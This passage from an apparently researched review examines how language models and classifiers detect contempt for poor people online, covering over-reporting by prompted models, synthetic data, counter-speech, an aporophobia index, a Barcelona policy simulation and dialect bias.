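GPT-4 was more useful as an assistant. When experts checked its labels and deleted the wrong ones, the F1 rose to 0.52 and the time they needed per post fell from 187 seconds to 29. The researchers then trained Flan-T5, a much smaller model, on about 8,200 posts, and it reached an F1 of 0.51. It scored 0.55 on harmful generalisations, about the same as the experts' 0.53. On opposition to local services, the experts' own score was only 0.17, so there was hardly any agreed standard to train a model on.

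The same study adds to the evidence that general classifiers miss contempt. Perspective gave most of the posts with harmful generalisations a toxicity score below 0.5. Some of those posts are mild, though. In one, the writer jokes about dressing at home like a homeless drug addict. The joke relies on a stereotype, but not every definition of toxicity would include it.

Karr and colleagues extended this work beyond Twitter. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 50,087 texts about homelessness from Reddit, X, news articles and city council meetings in ten US cities. They worked with two charities and the city government in South Bend, Indiana, where residents were arguing over the site of a new shelter. They added seven categories, such as facts, opinions, rhetorical questions and racism, to the existing nine.

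Three annotators trained by the charities labelled 1,698 of the texts, and a category counted if at least two annotators chose it. Six language models then labelled the same texts using written definitions, with or without five examples. Three were commercial (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4), and three were small open models that a city could run on its own computers.

Gemini, when given examples, had the best average F1 across the 16 categories, at 44 out of 100. This average, called macro-F1, gives every category equal weight, although the annotators found racism in 5 texts and factual claims in more than 1,400. Gemini's score rises to about 68 if every labelling decision counts equally. The lower figure is a better measure of how well it detects contempt, because the hostile categories are rare. The annotators found 118 harmful generalisations, 42 cases of opposition to local services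 and 23 judgements about who deserves help.

The commercial models' larger size gave them no clear advantage. On the nine categories that the two studies share, the Flan-T5 model that Ranjit and colleagues trained scored 42, the same as GPT-4.1 and Gemini when given examples. That was about 8 points below its score on the tweets it was built for.

### Why the totals come out too high

A city that monitors public opinion may care less about individual posts than about overall figures, such as the share that oppose a shelter. Karr and colleagues therefore measured each model's prevalence gap, which is the share of texts the model puts in a category minus the share the annotators put there.

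Suppose that annotators find opposition to a shelter in 25 of 1,000 posts, or 2.5%, and a model finds it in 140, or 14%. The prevalence gap is 11.5 points. A gap that large proves that the model's total is wrong, and at least 115 of its 140 posts must be false alarms. But a model that picks 25 posts and gets every one wrong has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not prove that a model's labels are right.

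The table gives the gaps in percentage points, averaged over prompts with and without examples. The share that the annotators found is in brackets.

| Model | Opposition to local services (2.5%) | Harmful generalisations (6.9%) | Who deserves help (1.4%) | Facts or claims (83.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +27.4 | +27.2 | +20.1 | −23.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +15.9 | +20.1 | +20.5 | −55.1 |
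| Phi-4 Mini | +14.4 | 0 | +4.5 | −61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.8 | +9.8 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0 | +9.8 | +17.8 | −7.6 |
| Grok-4 | +2.4 | 0 | +2.6 | −34.3 |
| Average | +11.5 | +11.1 | +12.9 | −30.5 |

Every model over-reported opposition to local services, and four of the six over-reported harmful generalisations. The small open models raise the averages, but the commercial ones are less accurate than their gaps from the annotators' rates suggest. GPT-4.1's rate for opposition was 4 percentage points above the annotators', which made it about two and a half times as high. GPT-4.1 also found judgements about who deserves help in about 19% of the texts, compared with the annotators' 1.4%.

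This pattern is partly arithmetic. If annotators find a category in 2.5% of texts, a model can under-report it by at most 2.5 points but over-report it by as much as 97.5. Labelling errors therefore tend to inflate rare categories and shrink common ones, as happened with facts and claims.

To find a more specific cause, Karr and colleagues examined 117 texts that at least three models had wrongly labelled as opposition. They compared these with 672 texts that no model had labelled as opposition and with the 42 genuine cases.

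| Share of texts containing | False alarms | Texts no model flagged | Genuine opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word about housing or homelessness | 90% | 72% | 93% |
| A question mark | 33% | 10% | 31% |
| A verb of opposition | 9% | 4% | 17% |

Like genuine opposition, the false alarms tend to mention housing and include questions, but they are only half as likely to contain a verb of opposition. The researchers conclude that the models use housing words and question marks as proxies for opposition. The models could therefore classify a question about when the new shelter will open (an invented example) as opposition to it.

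This explanation fits the figures but is unproven. The researchers also edited the false alarms and scored them with a simple stand-in model trained to recognise such texts. Removing housing words lowered the score for 74% of the edited texts, while removing question marks made no difference, perhaps because the stand-in ignored punctuation. Running the six language models on the edited texts would test the explanation more directly.

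The size of the gap also depends on choices that have nothing to do with how well a model understands a text:

- **How many annotators must agree.** On Reddit, a majority vote of the six models over-reported opposition by 10.9 points when two annotators had to agree. When one was enough, the same vote under-reported it by 5.3 points. Some of the supposed false alarms may therefore be posts in which one annotator did see opposition.
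- **How many models must agree.** Across all sources, the gap was 21.0 points if one model's label was enough, 5.7 if half had to agree, and −1.9 if two thirds had to. But that last change also lowered the F1 from 0.28 to 0.23, so the total became more accurate while the labels became worse.
- **The order of the prompt.** Qwen found opposition in 40% of the texts with the original prompt and in 13% when the researchers shuffled the definitions.

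Over-reporting has already affected published conclusions. An earlier version of the paper used GPT-4.1's labels for the whole collection and described "not in my backyard" as the most common negative attitude and the one with the highest engagement. The July 2026 version warns that GPT-4.1 over-reports this category, probably by including posts that support services, and that the engagement result should not be cited without correcting for this. In South Bend, such an error could have persuaded officials that residents opposed a shelter they supported.

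Human labels can correct the totals. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small model, on 48,389 texts that GPT-4.1 had labelled, then used half of the human labels to set its thresholds. On the other half, the model's gap for opposition was zero. Its macro-F1 was 35, compared with 25 when trained on human labels alone.

### Missing contempt or seeing too much of it

Older toxicity classifiers and prompted language models tend to fail in opposite ways. The classifiers tested by Kiritchenko and colleagues missed most contempt for poor people, while the language models tested on homelessness often reported hostility that annotators did not see. The first result is based on recall and the second on prevalence gaps, so they do not show that prompted models catch more contempt. In the study by Ranjit and colleagues, GPT-4 made both kinds of error, missing about a third of the correct categories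 and adding many wrong ones.

Each model errs in the direction of its training data or instructions, so the age of the technology is probably not the main reason for the contrast. RoBERTa is an older model, yet it over-reported aporophobia after training on DRAX, where 68% of the tweets express or discuss it. Toxicity classifiers miss contempt for the poor after training on collections in which annotators almost never flagged it. A prompt that lists "harmful generalisation" among the possible answers makes a model more likely to report it.

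In tests on other kinds of hate, most models also over-reported it. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini relabelled HateBenchSet and matched the human labels on 86% of the texts. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models as annotators. Mistral labelled 60% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech and Qwen 53%, while Zephyr tended not to label text as harmful.

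*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments about immigration, found an error like the one with encampments. Classifiers trained on a language model's labels produced four to five times as many false alarms on comments about border control as the number of such comments would predict, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. Only about 11 test comments concerned border control, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that models can mistake an opinion about policy for hatred of the people the policy affects.

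None of these tests covers poor people, and nobody appears to have published results for a current model on DRAX or the ten-city collection. Karr and colleagues ran their models between May and August 2025, and the DRAX experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones. In May 2026, Muti and colleagues still described classism detection as underexplored.

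A current model would probably not confuse a shelter's director with its residents, but it would still have to predict how three researchers had interpreted "Clean the homeless encampments now!". DRAX has been public since 2025, so a newer model may also have been trained on the answers.

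## What remedies are proposed, and what could go wrong?

Researchers propose better training data for classifiers, public replies to contemptuous posts, and measurements of contempt that governments could use in anti-poverty policy. The evidence is strongest for correcting labels and weakest for the claim that measuring contempt will help reduce poverty. The main danger is that a detector will silence people who argue about welfare, describe their own poverty or write in a working-class dialect.

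### Better labels

Kiritchenko and colleagues call for guidelines and training that teach annotators to recognise implied as well as open contempt for the poor. A small set of carefully labelled tweets from DRAX was enough for RoBERTa to match GPT-4o. But the dataset's makers did not compare trained and untrained annotators on the same tweets, so the benefit of the training itself is unknown. Training can also make annotators agree by teaching them one team's answer to disputed cases, such as tweets about encampments.

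Curto and colleagues took advice on their annotation over several rounds from the charities Arrels Fundació, Caritas and Motels4Now, among others. Such organisations know which stereotypes their clients face, but they also take positions on housing and welfare, so critics could object that their advice biases the labels.

Both teams say that poor people should help, but neither reports that any poor people labelled posts. Their judgements would not settle every dispute, because many people in *Voices of the Poor* described contempt from within their own communities. A dataset could record each annotator's label separately, along with whether that person has been poor. Developers could then see where annotators who have been poor disagree with those who have not, which a majority vote would hide.

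Curto and colleagues also plan to cover more languages, as well as images and video. Translating DRAX would not be enough, because its topics come from English tweets, most of them probably American. Each language needs its own posts and annotators who know the local stereotypes, so adding languages is the most expensive of the data remedies.

### Can language models write the missing examples?

Synthetic data would cost much less. Zhang and colleagues generated 791,000 statements, which cost about $120 in fees and took 40 hours of computing on a graphics processor. They had eight language models write in the voices of 2,285 characters. Six models then voted on each statement, which counted as hateful if at least four agreed. Training on a balanced selection of 67,452 statements raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 70.7% to 78.4% on four outside datasets.

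The method can cover new target groups, but adding "poor people" to its list would not be enough, because the voting instructions define hate speech by race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin. Models that followed this definition would label contempt for the poor as harmless, reproducing the fault in the human-labelled datasets.

The improvement also covers hate speech in general, and the evidence on implicit abuse is mixed. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 project by Hartvigsen and colleagues in which machine-written examples substantially improved detection of implicit toxicity. The review also reports a study in which each additional batch of GPT-4 examples helped less, and warns that synthetic data can pass on the biases of the model that wrote it.

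Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) report a more discouraging result in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*. They first used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase 51,000 openly harmful posts as implicit ones, which took about 136 hours. BERT failed to learn from the paraphrases, whether they replaced the original posts or were added to them.

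They then tried a narrower approach:

1. They trained BERT on an existing dataset and tested it on 500 carefully checked examples.
2. For each mistake, they found the 10 or 20 most similar training posts whose labels matched the wrong answer. These were the posts most likely to have misled the model.
3. They removed those posts, relabelled them with GPT-4o, or relabelled them and added implicit paraphrases.

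They did this with four training datasets and tested each version on three collections of implicit hate. The table averages the twelve results.

| Change to the training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.504 |
| Misleading posts removed | 0.548 |
| Misleading posts relabelled | 0.548 |
| Misleading posts relabelled, paraphrases added | 0.549 |

The synthetic paraphrases added almost nothing to F1. The paper's headline improvement of 12.9 points matches a single combination of datasets in which the researchers removed posts and added no synthetic text. Average recall rose from 38% to 60% with the paraphrases, but removing the misleading posts raised it to 62%.

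All the F1 scores are poor, since half of the test posts were implicit hate and random guessing would score about 0.50. The scores are low partly because flagging explicit hate counts as an error in the test collections, which penalises a model trained to flag both explicit and implicit hate.

These results favour correcting old labels for contempt toward the poor before generating new text. The comments in Civil Comments that mention the poor are an obvious place to start, because there are only about ten times as many as there are tweets in DRAX.

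Synthetic data may work particularly badly for sarcasm. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Cross-domain Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025) cites research in which synthetic examples improved the sorting of film reviews but often made irony detection worse. Nge and Wilson (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, likewise found that the benefit depends on the dataset, the model and the technique. Developers who train a classifier on synthetic examples about poor people would have to test it on real posts.

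### Replying instead of deleting

Kiritchenko and colleagues think platforms cannot simply ban contempt for the poor. They favour public awareness, government policy and counter-speech, which means replies that challenge a hostile post. Curto and colleagues propose that platforms remove severe posts and answer milder ones. They expect that posts reporting other people's contempt will often require action outside the platform. For example, if a user complains that police fine people for sleeping in doorways, the remedy is a change in policing.

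A reply might persuade the writer, or show other readers that not everyone agrees. It restricts speech less than deletion because it leaves the original post in place, but this means poor people can still read the insult.

Neither team tested whether replies reduce contempt for the poor. An experiment could randomly choose which hostile posts receive a reply, then compare what their writers post over the following months and survey people who read the exchanges. Findings about replies to racism might not apply to contempt for the poor. Many people who post racist abuse know that others disapprove of it, but annotators often saw nothing wrong with contempt for the poor, so replies that appeal to shared disapproval might be less effective.

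Replies to stereotypes are also hard to word, because denying a stereotype repeats it. A factual answer may work better. To counter the claim that only Black people are on welfare, Curto and colleagues cite a figure that 44% of Americans in poverty are white. But this figure measures poverty, not receipt of welfare, so a sceptic could dismiss it.

Software can also draft replies. *PEACE 2.0* (2026) presents a tool that classifies messages as hateful or not, explains the result and generates counter-speech. It can support its explanations with passages from a trusted collection of documents. But automatic replies would repeat the classifier's mistakes in public. The best model trained on DRAX misclassified a tweet defending homeless people as contempt, and a program that relied on it might post counter-speech in reply to that tweet.

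### An index of aporophobia

Comim, Borsi and Valerio Mendoza (2020), in *The Multi-dimensions of Aporophobia*, proposed a Global Aporophobia Index and divided rejection of the poor into macro, meso and micro dimensions. These correspond to relations between countries, national policy and individuals, according to *Discrimination against the poor has an impact on poverty*, a page from the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC. Comim and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

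Kiritchenko and colleagues suggest building such an index from social media. A classifier would count posts that express, report or challenge contempt in each region, and researchers would compare the totals with poverty and inequality over time. This would be faster than a survey, but a change in what people discuss could look like a change in contempt. How large the error can be follows from the share of posts that the classifier flags:

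flagged share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

If 5% of posts about poor people are contemptuous, a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 22% of posts. If contempt rises by a fifth, to 6%, the flagged share rises only to 22.4%. But if contempt stays at 5% and a change of subject in the news pushes the false-alarm rate to 22%, the flagged share rises to 23.9%, an increase almost five times as large as the one caused by the real rise in contempt.

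An index that counts reports and criticism of contempt would also rise when more people defended the poor. Data is harder to get than when Curto and colleagues collected their tweets, because Twitter has since begun charging for access.

Curto and colleagues suggest adding surveys, interviews and an implicit association test to learn what people think as well as what they post. An implicit association test infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words or pictures. IQS now offers one online to adults, the *Aporophobia Implicit Association Test (AporoIAT)*. Its volunteers are unlikely to represent the public, so it could not replace a survey.

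### A simulated Barcelona

Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024), in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, approached policy with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many artificial people follow simple rules. It has 100 agents with ages, incomes and rents drawn from data on four Barcelona districts. Each agent has needs such as food, shelter and friendship, whose satisfaction declines over time. A need's urgency is 1 minus its current satisfaction, and when an agent is free to choose, it takes the action with the highest score:

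score = sum over all needs of (expected satisfaction × urgency × importance)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's urgency is 0.8 for food and 0.4 for friendship, and that both have an importance of 1. Shopping would fully meet the need for food and do nothing for friendship, so it scores 0.8. Going out would fully meet the need for friendship and meet 0.3 of the need for food, so it scores 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64. The agent goes shopping, provided it can afford the food.

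The researchers then added six rules modelled on existing or proposed policies. Working with legal charities, they labelled three of the rules aporophobic. They ran each of the 64 combinations ten times, simulating four months each time, and measured the Gini coefficient of wealth, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything).

| Rule | Labelled aporophobic? | Effect on the Gini by itself |
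|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit of €700 a month | No | Lowers it |
| Minimum income of €735 a month for people with nothing | No | Raises it about 3.5% |
| Housing for homeless people | No | Raises it about 3.5% |
| €500 fine for sleeping on the street or petty crime | Yes | Raises it about 3.5% |
| Prison for people who cannot pay the fine | Yes | Raises it 18.3% |
| Eviction of people with nothing | Yes | Raises it 4.7% |

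The three aporophobic rules together raised the Gini coefficient by 20.8%, and the other three together lowered it by 18.8%. Aguilera and colleagues present this as evidence that aporophobia is related to inequality, but they call the model a proof of concept.

The result is largely built into the model's rules. Fining people who sleep on the street takes money from the poorest agents, and paying benefits gives money to agents who have little. The model contains no prejudice, voters or lawmakers, so it cannot show that contempt produces harsh laws or that reducing contempt would change them. The six rules also don't include a tax to pay for the benefits.

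Two of the three rules labelled helpful slightly increased inequality, although changes that small could be partly chance. The most unequal combination contained every rule except unemployment benefit. This suggests that ordinary redistribution accounts for much of the improvement, even though the paper presents action against discrimination as an alternative to relying on redistribution alone. The large effect of prison is more informative because it suggests that punishing people for unpaid fines could undo much of what benefits achieve.

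The Gini coefficient also measures inequality, not poverty. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) proposes a simulation that would address this by measuring what homeless people are able to do and be, such as staying healthy. It would assess policies such as a homelessness law under discussion in Barcelona.

### Arguments about policy

Both teams behind the aporophobia datasets acknowledge a tension between free speech and respect for equality and dignity. Given the errors and disputed labels on DRAX, a platform that deleted every post the best model flagged would remove posts from people discussing crime figures, shelters or immigration.

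The mistakes could also favour one political side. People who want to cut benefits may mention drugs or idleness more often than people who want to raise them, so a model that reacts to those words would flag more posts that support cuts. Developers could check for this by testing the model on matched pairs of posts that argue for and against the same policy without saying anything about poor people's character, since a fair model would flag neither post.

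Even a detector that only counts posts or selects some for human review carries risks. The researchers list "dual use" among them, meaning that people can use a tool for purposes its makers did not intend. For example, a model trained to find reports of aporophobia will find many posts that accuse officials of mistreating the poor. A government could use it to study those complaints or identify the people making them.

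### Poor people's own words

Someone who has been homeless might write, "I was a junkie and I slept in doorways for two years" (an invented example). The post uses contemptuous words to describe the writer's own life. A classifier could easily misclassify it, as the best DRAX model did with the warning about heroin. Neither aporophobia study measured false alarms on posts by poor people. Charities could help measure them by collecting such accounts with the writers' permission.

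Dialect may add to the problem. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) tested speech recognition, language modelling and grammar correction on 95,000 utterances from 19 television shows and films, which they classified by the characters' class, race and region. They did not test a toxicity classifier. Speech recognition made fewer errors on American shows about white or higher-class characters. Such errors could affect video moderation, because a wrongly transcribed word can hide an insult or create one.

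For language modelling, the paper reports perplexity, which is higher when the wording is less predictable to a model. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 200 would have a perplexity of 200. In American shows, the average was 329 for lower-class Black characters and 260 for middle- and upper-class Black characters. The paper concludes that lower status leads to higher perplexity, but the pattern is less regular among white characters, whose averages were 275 for lower-class, 229 for middle-class and 302 for upper-class characters. The upper-class figure comes from one show, *Arrested Development*, so it may reflect that show's writing more than its characters' class.

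Grammar correction software can erase an account of hardship. A character in *Trainspotting* says he is "off the skag" ("skag" is Scottish slang for heroin), and the software changed this to "off the grid".

Cercas Curry and colleagues studied scripted characters and had to score whole shows instead of individual speakers. Their study is reasonable evidence that language software handles some varieties of English worse than others, but only indirect evidence that toxicity classifiers will treat working-class users unfairly.

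*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how hate-speech verdicts vary with ethnic and national dialect, though not with class. It found that dialect features changed models' verdicts more often than a statement of the speaker's identity did. In the earlier version (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024), a small Llama model rewrote 3,000 posts in African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English, and four language models classified each version. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

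| Model | Lowest rate for any dialect | Highest rate for any dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.7% (Jamaican) | 10.7% (Indian) |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.9% (Jamaican) | 12.6% (British) |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.1% (Jamaican) | 15.3% (Singaporean) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% (African-American) | 23.0% (Singaporean) |

Many hateful posts became "not hateful", while harmless posts were more likely to become "hateful" in African-American or Jamaican English than in the other dialects. This second error would silence innocent users.

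Some of the changes probably came from the rewriting rather than the dialect. In one example, the mock British English version turned a wish to shoot children into a wish to give them "a good ol' fashioned British bashing". That is less violent, so a milder verdict is not clearly a mistake. The rewriting model also refused 372 of 15,000 requests, and each refusal was classified as if it were the post. If all the refusals concerned hateful posts, they would make up 12% of the hateful rewrites.

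A better test would compare real posts by working-class writers with posts on the same subjects by middle-class writers. Researchers would have to record the writers' class, and Cercas Curry and colleagues warn that showing how language differs between classes creates a risk of profiling. They used fictional characters to avoid that risk.
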